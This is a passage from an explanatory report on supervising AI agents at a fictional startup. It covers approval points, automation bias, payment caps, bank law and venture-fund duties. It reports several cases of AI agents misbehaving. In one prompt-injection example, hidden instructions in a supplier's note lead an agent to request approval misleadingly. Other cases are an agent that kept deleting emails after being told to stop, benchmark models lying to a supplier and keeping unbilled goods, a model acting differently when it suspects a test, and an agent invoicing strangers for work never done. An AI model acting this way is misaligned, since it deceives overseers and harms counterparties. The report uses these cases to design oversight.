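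Many users eventually stop reviewing individual actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the software approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the AI agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent's work. That can work for programmers, who can undo most mistakes. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's wider sample appeared irreversible. But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and Larkfield's AI agent spends most of its time emailing investors.

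Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the overreaching ones. For another group, a model screened the actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven overreaching ones, and users approved 46% of those. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and later approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. A mandate that mostly tells the agent to ask the founder first may therefore protect Larkfield less than it appears to.

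Expertise only partly protects against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

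*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The effect was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. A founder knows the company and will bear the consequences of the deal, which should help them resist the bias, but they may be reading a liquidation preference for the first time.

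Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. They caught 82% of simple slips, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no clear difference. Larkfield's founder would probably notice a misprinted revenue figure, but could easily miss one good month presented as a steady growth rate.

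### Where to put the approval points

If 130 investors each asked 20 questions, a founder who approved every answer would have to make 2,600 approvals. At 33 seconds each, the median time in one experiment with a detailed approval screen, that would take about 24 hours of continuous reading. If 1% of the answers were wrong and the founder caught 5% of those, as the tired testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the founder would stop about one of the 26 wrong answers.

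People who get too many approval requests often turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging or mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the software had approved actions automatically, sometimes because users had turned off all approval requests.

A company can keep the number of requests small by sorting actions before they reach a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that first blocks whatever a rule forbids, then allows low-risk actions, and sends only the rest to a person. At Larkfield, software could always block a message that accepts a term sheet, and always send an approved answer to an approved recipient. That would leave six approval points:

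| Approval point | What the person decides | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Which funds to approach, and with what message | Chief executive, in batches | The AI agent sends nothing |
| Confidential figures | Whether this fund may see this document | Finance chief | The document stays closed |
| Counter-offer outside the limits | Whether to make an exception | Chief executive, within the board's resolution | The AI agent makes no new offer |
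| Term sheet | Whether to accept, including any exclusivity | Chief executive and one other director | Larkfield has not accepted |
| Signature | Whether this version is the approved deal | Chief executive, after counsel confirms the version | Nobody signs |
| Change of bank details | Whether the new account really belongs to Larkfield | Two people, one of whom phones the bank | The old details stand |

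The chief executive can approve first contacts together, using a one-page plan that lists 20 funds and a reason for each. But one approval at the start isn't enough for the whole round. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 people preferred to confirm an AI agent's work at points during a task rather than only at the end. In a fundraise, the term sheet and the signature are natural points to stop for approval.

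For a change of bank details, Larkfield should also phone each investor on a number the investor already has, because a thief who controls the mailbox can answer any email asking whether the new details are genuine.

### What the approver must see

An approver can't judge a request that leaves out important facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report". The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor, and the request looks proper because it doesn't mention that the file contains the invoices.

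Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half the requests were unsafe. With only a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact file and recipient cut this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full history cut it to 33%. Rearranging the same facts around the consequence of the action cut it to 24%, though with so few people that last improvement could be due to chance. The best screen raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, and people using it also refused slightly more legitimate requests.

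Suppose Larkfield has offered Harrow a deal at $40 million pre-money. Harrow returns a draft with the same valuation and one new clause, which counts a pool of shares for future employees in that valuation. The AI agent proposes to agree. A request that read "Confirm $40 million with Harrow?" would hide the cost. A better one would show:

- **Exact text:** the complete message and draft, as the software will send them
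- **Change since the last approved version:** the new clause on the employee pool, highlighted
- **Effect on ownership:** price falls from $5.00 to $4.375 a share; existing holders keep 70%, down from 80%
- **Limit affected:** the mandate requires existing holders to keep at least 76%
- **Source of each figure:** 8,000,000 existing shares, from the share register, which the finance chief checked on Monday

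Ordinary software should build this screen from the draft and the share register. If the AI agent wrote the summary, an instruction hidden in Harrow's draft could mislead both the agent and the approver. Even people using either of the two most detailed screens approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Someone should therefore check in advance any figure that has passed through several spreadsheets.

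A second opinion from other AI models may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed cases with advice from ChatGPT, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on three other models' judgments. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Larkfield could have a model from a different developer rate each draft in the same way.

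Refusing should take no more effort than approving. Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, when they also had to supply the right one, so overall accuracy barely changed. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action ("not at this price") and ruling out a whole approach ("never offer a board seat"). They also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so ten approvals in a row shouldn't become a standing permission.

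### From approval to signature

Larkfield needs two approvers where an error would be costly and hard to reverse: accepting a term sheet, signing, changing bank details and loosening the mandate. If each approver independently misses 40% of bad requests, both will miss 16% of them (0.40 × 0.40). The benefit shrinks if the second approver sees that the first has approved, or if both rely on the same faulty summary. The second approver should therefore decide without seeing the first decision and get the document directly from counsel.

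Every approval should expire after a set period, such as 24 hours, and lapse at once if anyone changes the text. An unanswered request should count as refused, so Larkfield should turn off any workflow software feature that approves requests automatically when a deadline passes. If an investor wants an answer tonight and nobody is available, the AI agent can send a prepared reply that gives a date for a decision. However, once the founder knows that the AI agent has sent something unauthorised, staying silent is dangerous, because letting the investor proceed could ratify the deal.

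A digital fingerprint can tie the signature to the approved version. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the contents of a file, and changing even one comma produces a different code. The procedure would be:

1. Counsel combines the contract and all its schedules into one final file.
2. The software calculates the hash and stores it with each person's approval.
3. Before opening the file for signature, the signing service calculates the hash again.
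4. If the codes differ, the file goes back to the approvers.

If the hash leaves out a schedule, such as the list of shareholders, someone could change that schedule without changing the hash. The AI agent must also have no access to the signing account. A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed, so the approvers still have to read it.

The log should record the request, everything on the approval screen, who decided, when and why, the version of the mandate in force, and what the software then sent. Nobody, including the chief executive, should be able to edit it. In a dispute, the log could help Larkfield show that it took care, or help an investor show that the founder saw a false figure and approved it.

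*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing and failures also need testing. Larkfield can test its approvers by warning them that some drafts will contain planted errors, then planting errors in drafts that the software will never send. If the approvers catch 12 of 20, their observed catch rate is 60%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

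### Stopping the AI agent

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop. A stop control therefore has to work outside the model. At Larkfield, the control should cut the agent's access to the mailbox and the data room and cancel all queued messages.

Larkfield's mandate lets one person stop the AI agent, but restarting it should require two people. Stopping it by mistake delays work by a few hours, while restarting it wrongly could let it send another hundred emails. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director could not authorise an AI agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority.

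The chief executive should send the message ending the mandate from an account investors recognise, using a contact list stored outside the AI agent's systems. A company can usually withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it, so the message should expressly withdraw any open offers: "Our AI agent no longer acts for Larkfield. We withdraw every open proposal it sent. Please contact me directly." Larkfield should practise the whole procedure with test accounts before the round begins.

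### When the company has only one person

A company can consist of one founder and several AI agents, as Polsia reportedly did. In such a company, the founder writes the mandate, approves the exceptions and benefits from the result. Suppose a fund offers a low price for the company's new shares but would also buy $1 million of the founder's own shares. The founder might accept terms that are bad for employees with options or for earlier investors whose notes will convert into shares, and nobody else would see the approval request.

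An outside director is the best second approver for the deal itself. Directors owe duties to the company, can vote on the funding round and can question the founder's motives. But a founder with most of the votes can usually remove a director, and a friend who joins the board as a favour may approve anything. The company could agree with its investors to make removal harder.

Counsel is better placed to check the documents. A lawyer will recognise an unusual preference and can confirm that the signature copy matches the approved draft. But the lawyer takes instructions from the founder and usually can't tell whether the revenue figure is right or the price is fair. A lawyer who starts making business decisions may also weaken legal privilege, which protects legal advice from disclosure in court.

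Existing investors understand prices and have money at stake, but they may also be buyers in the new round. An investor with a right to join it gains from a lower price and could learn what rival funds have offered. Such an investor can reasonably confirm a change of bank details but shouldn't choose between competing offers.

A solo founder could ask an outside director to approve the term sheet, counsel to confirm the version to be signed, and an outside accountant to check the figures in the answer bank. Until those people are in place, the AI agent should only prepare drafts. If the same founder approves again the next morning, they may catch a mistake they made while tired, but any conflict of interest will remain.

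### What official texts require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), disregard the output and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

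These duties depend on whether the Act classifies a system as high-risk. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) explains, for example, that diagnostic AI needs human oversight because the Act treats it as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and assessing individuals' creditworthiness, but not raising money from investors, so Larkfield's AI agent almost certainly falls outside Article 14. Checking whether an individual investor is rich enough to take part uses some of the same data as a credit check, but for a different purpose.

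Singapore's guidance is broader but voluntary. MDDI announced it on 22 January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), it addresses every organisation that deploys AI agents in Singapore, so it would cover a fundraise there. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* reports that it asks organisations to limit an agent's powers and access in advance, and to define "significant checkpoints" that require human approval.

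US guidance is voluntary for a company like Larkfield too. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organisations to define, assess and document human oversight, and to be able to switch off a system that does not work as intended. FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests that brokers consider where to keep a "human in the loop". No general federal law requires a person to approve what an AI agent writes to investors.

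### Human control or hard limits?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as they hand over more control to AI agents. In a fundraise, this argument is strongest for harm that nobody thought to forbid, because a person may notice it even when no rule is broken.

The experiments give some support to the opposite view, that hard limits protect better than human review. In Yan's study, people approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that the screening model referred to them. Hossain and colleagues tested a program that traced where each file came from and blocked forbidden or unclear actions. It cut the share of unsafe actions that one AI agent completed from 43% to 5%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

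Automated checks also have problems. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial AI agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer they have little or no control over. Much of the evidence that automated checks work also comes from vendors. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attacks using hidden instructions succeeded against its newest models with the automated check on, but the software developer Simon Willison wants more independent confirmation.

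The two views conflict less than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues' highest level of autonomy is a system that can write and run its own code. An AI agent that can only submit proposals for another program to check has far less autonomy. A hard limit is also a human decision, made in advance by someone who isn't tired or facing a deadline.

Hard limits work best for actions the company would never allow, such as the AI agent signing a contract. They work much less well for choices such as whether to take a high price with a participating preference or a lower price without one. Anthropic's automated check had to recognise clearly dangerous commands, whereas a bad term sheet can look ordinary. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

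## Giving the AI agent access to the company's accounts

Once the round closes, Larkfield receives $10 million and starts to spend it. An AI agent can match invoices to orders, detect double charges and pay suppliers on time. To do that, it needs some control over the money, but most AI agents that have run real businesses so far have lost money.

### Shops run by AI agents

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month, when the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave out discount codes when customers pressed for them, and for a time told people to pay into an account that it had made up. It also didn't take up a customer's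 offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, saying only that it would keep the request in mind.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared in the second phase. The AI agent now ran on newer models, could see what it had paid for each item, and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. But it still couldn't make payments itself, so a person checked every purchase. The better results are therefore weak evidence of how it would have done with a bank card.

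Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI "chief executive" that ran on the same model. The chief executive approved roughly 89% of requests to treat customers leniently and refused more than 100. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. Both AI agents were ready to fix a price for onions to be delivered in January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A second copy of the same model would be a poor substitute for a second approver at Larkfield.

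The AI shopkeeper did worse with outsiders than with colleagues. Futurism reports that in a trial at the Wall Street Journal, it started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

### Better scores, more losses

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, which makes models easier to compare. A model gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

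A newer model isn't always better at running a shop. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in a simulated year of running a vending machine. It placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, and it suspected throughout that suppliers and customers were part of a test. It was right, but if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, any simulation is a weaker guide to how it will handle real money.

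High scores can also hide misconduct. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, and the rival matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol, which finished with $14,428, kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. The simulation counts only the final balance, but a real supplier could demand payment from the company.

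Andon Labs' real shops have done worse than the simulated ones. Its San Francisco store had a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), citing an SFGate reporter's visit, says the store had no customers and was losing money fast by September 2026.

The company's café in Stockholm opened in April 2026 under an AI agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported in May that the café had made $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of more than $21,000, although much of the spending went on one-time setup costs. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon Labs employee quoted by Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge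 of an Entire Coffee Shop*, suspected that Mona forgot old orders when they no longer fitted in the text the model could process at once. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that in November the café still had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the takings.

The most recent test let models choose their own businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, explains that each business got $1,000, a US bank account and a debit card, and opened on 30 November. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* were:

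| Model (five businesses each) | Sales | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All fifteen companies lost money, $2,742 in total, and the model that sold nothing ranked first. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable. Andon Labs attributes that conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Three days is a short time for a new business to earn back its advertising, so the test is better evidence of how the models spend than of whether they could eventually make a profit.

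An AI agent can also lose a large sum in one transaction. In February 2026 a stranger on X asked Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, for four SOL, worth a few hundred dollars. The agent instead sent about 52 million of its LOBSTAR tokens, around 5% of all that existed, and nobody could reverse the transfer. Press reports put the tokens' paper value at $250,000 or more. The developer said a crash had wiped the agent's memory of what the wallet held.

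### Capping the cost of a mistake

Larkfield should start by keeping most of its money where the AI agent can't spend it. It can leave the investors' $10 million in a main account and give the agent a separate account with $40,000 for a month's routine bills. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a smaller version of this arrangement, in which an agent had $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card. The agent ended the day with $250.50 and could not have lost more than $350 from those two sources.

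The separate account needs to have no overdraft or automatic refill. If software topped it up to $40,000 every night, the AI agent could lose $880,000 in a month with 22 working days. Wages and taxes should come from the main account. Andon Labs does something similar at its San Francisco store, where it employs the two workers itself and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026).

Next come the limits. A cap of $5,000 per payment sounds cautious, but an AI agent can make many payments:

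20 payments × $5,000 = $100,000 a day

Larkfield therefore also needs a cap on the total, such as $10,000 in any 24 hours. If the cap instead reset at midnight, the AI agent could send $10,000 at 11:55 p.m. and another $10,000 ten minutes later.

Splitting a payment can also defeat a limit. If payments above $5,000 need a person's approval, a supplier's $24,000 invoice could be paid in five payments of $4,800 without anyone at Larkfield approving them. A dishonest supplier might ask for this, but an AI agent could also do it without meaning to evade the limit, by trying a smaller amount after the software refuses the full one. The approval rule should apply to the total Larkfield pays a supplier over any 30 days. The second payment would then need approval because it would bring the total to $9,600. If the supplier spread its invoices across five company names, the daily cap would still stop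 the third payment.

The AI agent should pay only suppliers on an approved list that people maintain. The list has to include account numbers as well as names, because a common fraud is to send an invoice that looks like a regular supplier's but gives a new account. If a supplier's account number changes, Larkfield should treat the supplier as new and phone someone it already knows there to confirm the change.

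For large payments and payments to new suppliers, the AI agent can prepare the transfer and two people can release it. Larkfield should set this up in the bank's own system, so that the AI agent's login cannot release payments. Two people can still miss an error. In 2020, three people approved a Citibank transfer that they thought would send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it sent nearly $900 million.

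Delaying the first payment to a new supplier gives people another chance to notice fraud. If the payment waits two working days, the finance chief will see it on the list of pending payments before the money leaves. Some companies send $1 first as a test, but that shows only that the account exists, not that it belongs to the supplier.

Someone should compare the bank's record with the invoices and the goods received every morning. The AI agent's own record of its spending is no substitute, since it may omit orders or include ones it never placed. Comparing new orders with the stock on the shelf would also have caught Mona's glove order, which no payment limit would have stopped. Daily checks limit the loss from an error. If the agent can spend $10,000 a day, an error caught within 24 hours costs at most $10,000, but one that lasts four days can empty the account.

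Finally, Larkfield must be able to cut the AI agent off. The AI agent needs its own login and card, so that cancelling them doesn't lock out the finance chief. Larkfield also has to cancel scheduled transfers and notify suppliers that have stored the card number. For AI agents that run on a company's own computers, Blycha and colleagues mention an NVIDIA platform, launched in September 2026, that can use separate hardware to quarantine an AI agent that tries to leave its restricted environment.

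These controls limit what the AI agent can pay, but it can do harm without paying anyone. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven AI agents with $300 each spent only about $360 in total on real transactions. One, running on Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. The researchers cancelled the invoices at once. Larkfield should therefore withhold the power to send invoices, borrow or sign supply contracts unless the AI agent's job requires it.

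### Signed payment mandates

A bank that receives a payment request from software can't easily tell whether anybody wanted the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, is meant to solve this with digital signatures. The signer's device uses a secret key to produce a code from the text being signed. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code against the text, and the check fails if the text has been changed.

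The protocol uses signed records called mandates, which are narrower than the mandate that governs Larkfield's fundraise. In the version Google first published, a purchase made while the buyer is away works roughly like this:

1. Larkfield's finance chief tells the AI agent to buy ten laptops for at most $1,200 each by Friday. The software turns this into an "intent mandate", and she signs it on her phone.
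2. The AI agent finds a seller and shows it the mandate.
3. The seller lists the exact goods and the price, and signs the list to commit itself to them.
4. The AI agent checks the list against the intent mandate. If the seller isn't sure what the buyer wants, it can ask her to come back and confirm.
5. A "payment mandate" tells the card company or bank that an AI agent took part and whether a person was present.
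6. The payment goes through, and everyone keeps the signed records in case of a dispute.

If the finance chief is present, she sees the final list and signs it as well, in a "cart mandate". This is stronger evidence because she has approved the actual purchase, not only a description of it.

The signatures prove that someone with the finance chief's key approved a particular text and that nobody has altered it since. They don't prove that she read it, that she held the phone herself, that Larkfield had authorized her to spend $12,000, or that the laptops are any good. If she signs ten intent mandates for $5,000 each, each can be valid even if the $50,000 total exceeds the company's budget, so Larkfield still needs its own spending caps. The protocol started with card purchases from online sellers, which makes it less useful for large supplier invoices, which businesses often pay by bank transfer.

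Several companies have published alternatives. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol gives the seller a payment token that works only for that seller and up to a set amount, so the AI agent never handles the card number. Mastercard's Agent Pay also replaces the card number with a token that is tied to a registered AI agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has AI agents sign their requests to websites, which helps a shop tell a customer's AI agent from a malicious bot. Coinbase's x402 lets software pay for web services directly, usually in stablecoins (digital tokens that track a currency such as the dollar). It suits payments of a few cents, but the payer generally can't reverse a payment.

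All of these depend on knowing which AI agent is making a request. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on that in early 2026. In February its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper for a project on identifying AI agents, controlling what they can access and recording what they do. The paper invites comments and does not set a standard. Companies can already use older login standards such as OAuth, or products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. But Blycha and colleagues say some legal questions remain open, such as how a company should resolve a conflict between its own AI agents and what the legal position is when an agent exceeds its authority.

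### Who bears the loss from a wrong transfer

Suppose the AI agent pays a fake invoice by wiring $4,800 to a thief. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted, governs wires and most other transfers that a business tells its bank to send.

A bank that pays on an order the customer didn't authorise must normally refund the money with interest. Banks avoid this liability by agreeing a security procedure with the customer, such as a code sent to a registered device. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order counts as the customer's even if nobody at the company authorised it. The customer can still shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order came neither from someone it trusted with payments nor from someone who got access through a source it controlled.

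The exception will rarely help Larkfield. Larkfield gave the AI agent a working login, so the order will usually be authorised. Even if the agent exceeded its instructions, the order still passed the security procedure. Larkfield could argue that software isn't a "person", the word used in the exception. No court appears to have decided that point, but a judge would probably treat the order as Larkfield's own act.

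The customer sending a payment also normally bears the loss from simple errors, such as a duplicate payment or an extra zero. The customer does not bear the loss if it followed a procedure agreed with the bank for detecting errors, and the bank would have caught the mistake by following it too.

The agreement with the bank is therefore worth reading before the AI agent gets a login. Article 4A lets the customer restrict in writing which orders the bank may accept. If the agreement contains the $10,000 daily limit and the bank sends $15,000 in one day, Larkfield has a good argument for a refund. If the limit appears only in the AI agent's instructions, the bank has done nothing wrong by making the payment.

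A company that refuses its bank's safeguards may have to bear the loss if money is stolen from its account. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), thieves wired $440,000 from an escrow company's account to Cyprus. The company had declined in writing to require two people for each transfer, and a federal appeals court ruled that it had to bear the loss. A startup that turns off that requirement because it slows down the AI agent could face the same result.

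Putting the right name on a payment may not stop it from going to the wrong account. Under Article 4A, the receiving bank may generally rely on the account number alone if it doesn't know that the name and number identify different people. In the euro area, banks have had to compare the name and number since October 2025 and warn the payer if they don't match.

Once the receiving bank has accepted the money, Larkfield usually has to recover it from the recipient, who may have spent it. Even an honest recipient may resist. Some Revlon lenders refused to return about $500 million to Citibank, which won only on appeal, two years later.

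Consumers get more protection. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a consumer who reports a lost card or code within two business days loses at most $50 to unauthorised transfers. A consumer who reports it later usually loses at most $500, but can lose more by ignoring a bank statement for more than 60 days. The Act covers only personal accounts and excludes wires. It also treats a transfer as authorised if the consumer gave the card or code to the person who made it and hadn't yet told the bank that this person could no longer make transfers. It is unsettled whether giving an AI agent a login counts the same way, so the $50 limit may not protect a founder who runs company spending through a personal account.

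### When the bank locks the AI agent out

The bank may refuse to deal with the AI agent. Account agreements commonly forbid customers to share their passwords, and fraud systems check for software that logs in as the customer. Other software ran into this problem before AI agents did. In 2019 new security measures at PNC, a large US bank, stopped many customers from linking their accounts to the payment app Venmo through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks.

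Banks have good reason to be careful, because an AI agent and a thief's program can look the same to them. They also have a commercial reason to keep customers on their own apps. Shops, too, must decide whether to let AI agents use customers' accounts. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI agent that shopped through customers' accounts, arguing that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's.

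Many business banks offer an official connection for payment software, with its own login and limits. Larkfield should ask for one, get written confirmation that an AI agent may use it, and keep a second way to pay urgent bills. It shouldn't disguise the agent as its finance chief. If the bank notices, it may freeze the account, possibly on the day wages are due, and the breach of the bank agreement would weaken any later claim for a refund.

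### Limits that investors set

The investors' contracts restrict Larkfield's spending too, and the bank doesn't enforce those restrictions. The purchase agreement usually states what the company may use the money for. It often says "general corporate purposes", which rules out very little, but some investors forbid using the money to buy the founder's shares or repay loans from the founder.

Payment limits can miss these restrictions because they measure each payment, while the contracts often measure the whole commitment. Suppose the investors' director must approve any contract above $75,000 that isn't in the board's yearly budget. The AI agent signs up for software at $4,000 a month for two years. Each payment is below the $5,000 threshold, but the contract is worth

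24 × $4,000 = $96,000

and Larkfield broke its promise to the investors when the AI agent accepted the terms. The check therefore has to come before signing and use the full value of the contract.

Other restrictions don't depend on the amount. Investors often want a say in deals between the company and its insiders, so a $2,000 payment to a design firm owned by the founder's sister might need approval. The invoice wouldn't show the connection, so someone at Larkfield has to give the payment software a list of insiders and their businesses.

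A supplier that didn't know about the investors' rights can usually enforce its contract with Larkfield, and the investors can then bring a claim against Larkfield for breaking its agreement with them. A veto in the certificate of incorporation gives the investors stronger protection, because a transaction that violates the certificate may be invalid.

The largest sum at risk is Larkfield's unspent cash. US deposit insurance normally covers only $250,000 per company at each bank, so a startup with almost $10 million has reason to move some of it into money-market funds or short-term government debt. Investors often require the startup to follow a board-approved investment policy. An AI agent told to "earn more on our spare cash" could choose something riskier. The agent can compare rates and report balances, but it should not be able to move the money.

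## Letting an AI agent invest other people's money

Harrow Ventures, the fund that wants a stake in Larkfield, invests money for pension schemes, universities and other investors. If its AI agent makes bad investments, those investors bear the loss, so Harrow has stricter legal duties than a company spending its own money.

### Which funds let software decide

Some hedge funds have let software choose their trades for decades, and the AI Powered Equity ETF, a listed US fund launched in 2017, picks shares using a computer model's rankings. Venture funds are more cautious. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital*, Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026) interviewed people introducing AI tools in the industry and found that the tools sped up the search for companies and due diligence, but people still made the final decisions.

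Publicity sometimes makes AI investors sound more autonomous than they are. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong firm, announced that it had appointed an algorithm to its board, but a partner later described it as an observer. AngelList's *Agent Fund* describes a fund that "operates semi-autonomously" and plans investments of $50,000 to $100,000, but also refers to "key human decisions" that automated tools support. AgFunderNews' *How AgFunder is using AI to build a venture firm that remembers* acknowledges that, in tests, the firm's AI agents still retrieve incomplete information, choose the wrong tools and give up too early.

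Firm evidence that software alone has committed a venture fund's money is hard to find. One way to test such a claim is to ask who could have stopped the payment after the software recommended the investment. False claims can also lead to penalties. In 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC $400,000 in total to settle charges that they had lied about their use of AI.

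Ordinary investors have gone further than venture funds in letting AI agents invest. According to *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), thousands of AI agents already trade with their users' money. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that US lawmakers questioned the SEC about the practice after the broker Robinhood introduced AI trading tools. In their letter, quoted in Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, the lawmakers asked about brokers' responsibilities and "the accountability of AI developers".

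### What Harrow owes its investors

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, anyone in the business of advising others on securities for pay is an investment adviser. That includes a firm that picks a fund's investments. Larger advisers must normally register with the SEC, but Morgan Lewis' *SEC Adopts Rules Exempting Venture Capital Fund Advisers from SEC Registration* describes an exemption for those that advise only venture capital funds. Exempt advisers must still file reports about themselves and their funds.

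The exemption depends on what the fund holds, so an AI agent could lose it by accident. Under the definition that FindLaw reproduces, a venture fund must tell investors that it pursues a venture strategy and give them no ordinary right to withdraw their money. It may borrow no more than 15% of its capital, for at most 120 days. It may buy assets other than qualifying investments and short-term holdings only if those other assets then make up no more than 20% of its capital. New shares that Harrow buys from Larkfield qualify, but shares it buys from Larkfield's founder don't, because the fund must buy directly from the company.

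Suppose Harrow manages one $200 million fund, which can therefore hold $40 million of non-qualifying assets. Its AI agent puts $50 million of idle cash into six-month US Treasury bills. The bills are among the safest investments available, but Treasuries count as short-term holdings only if they mature within 60 days, so all $50 million is non-qualifying and Harrow may now have to register.

An exempt adviser still owes its client a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put the client's interests first. The client here is the fund itself, though a separate rule forbids advisers to mislead the fund's investors. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides the fiduciary duty in two:

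- **Care:** the adviser must give advice in the client's best interest, get good terms when it chooses the brokers, and monitor the investments for as long as it has agreed to.
- **Loyalty:** the adviser must remove its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to consent. If the vendor of Harrow's AI agent also took fees from startups that the agent recommended, Harrow would have to deal with that conflict.

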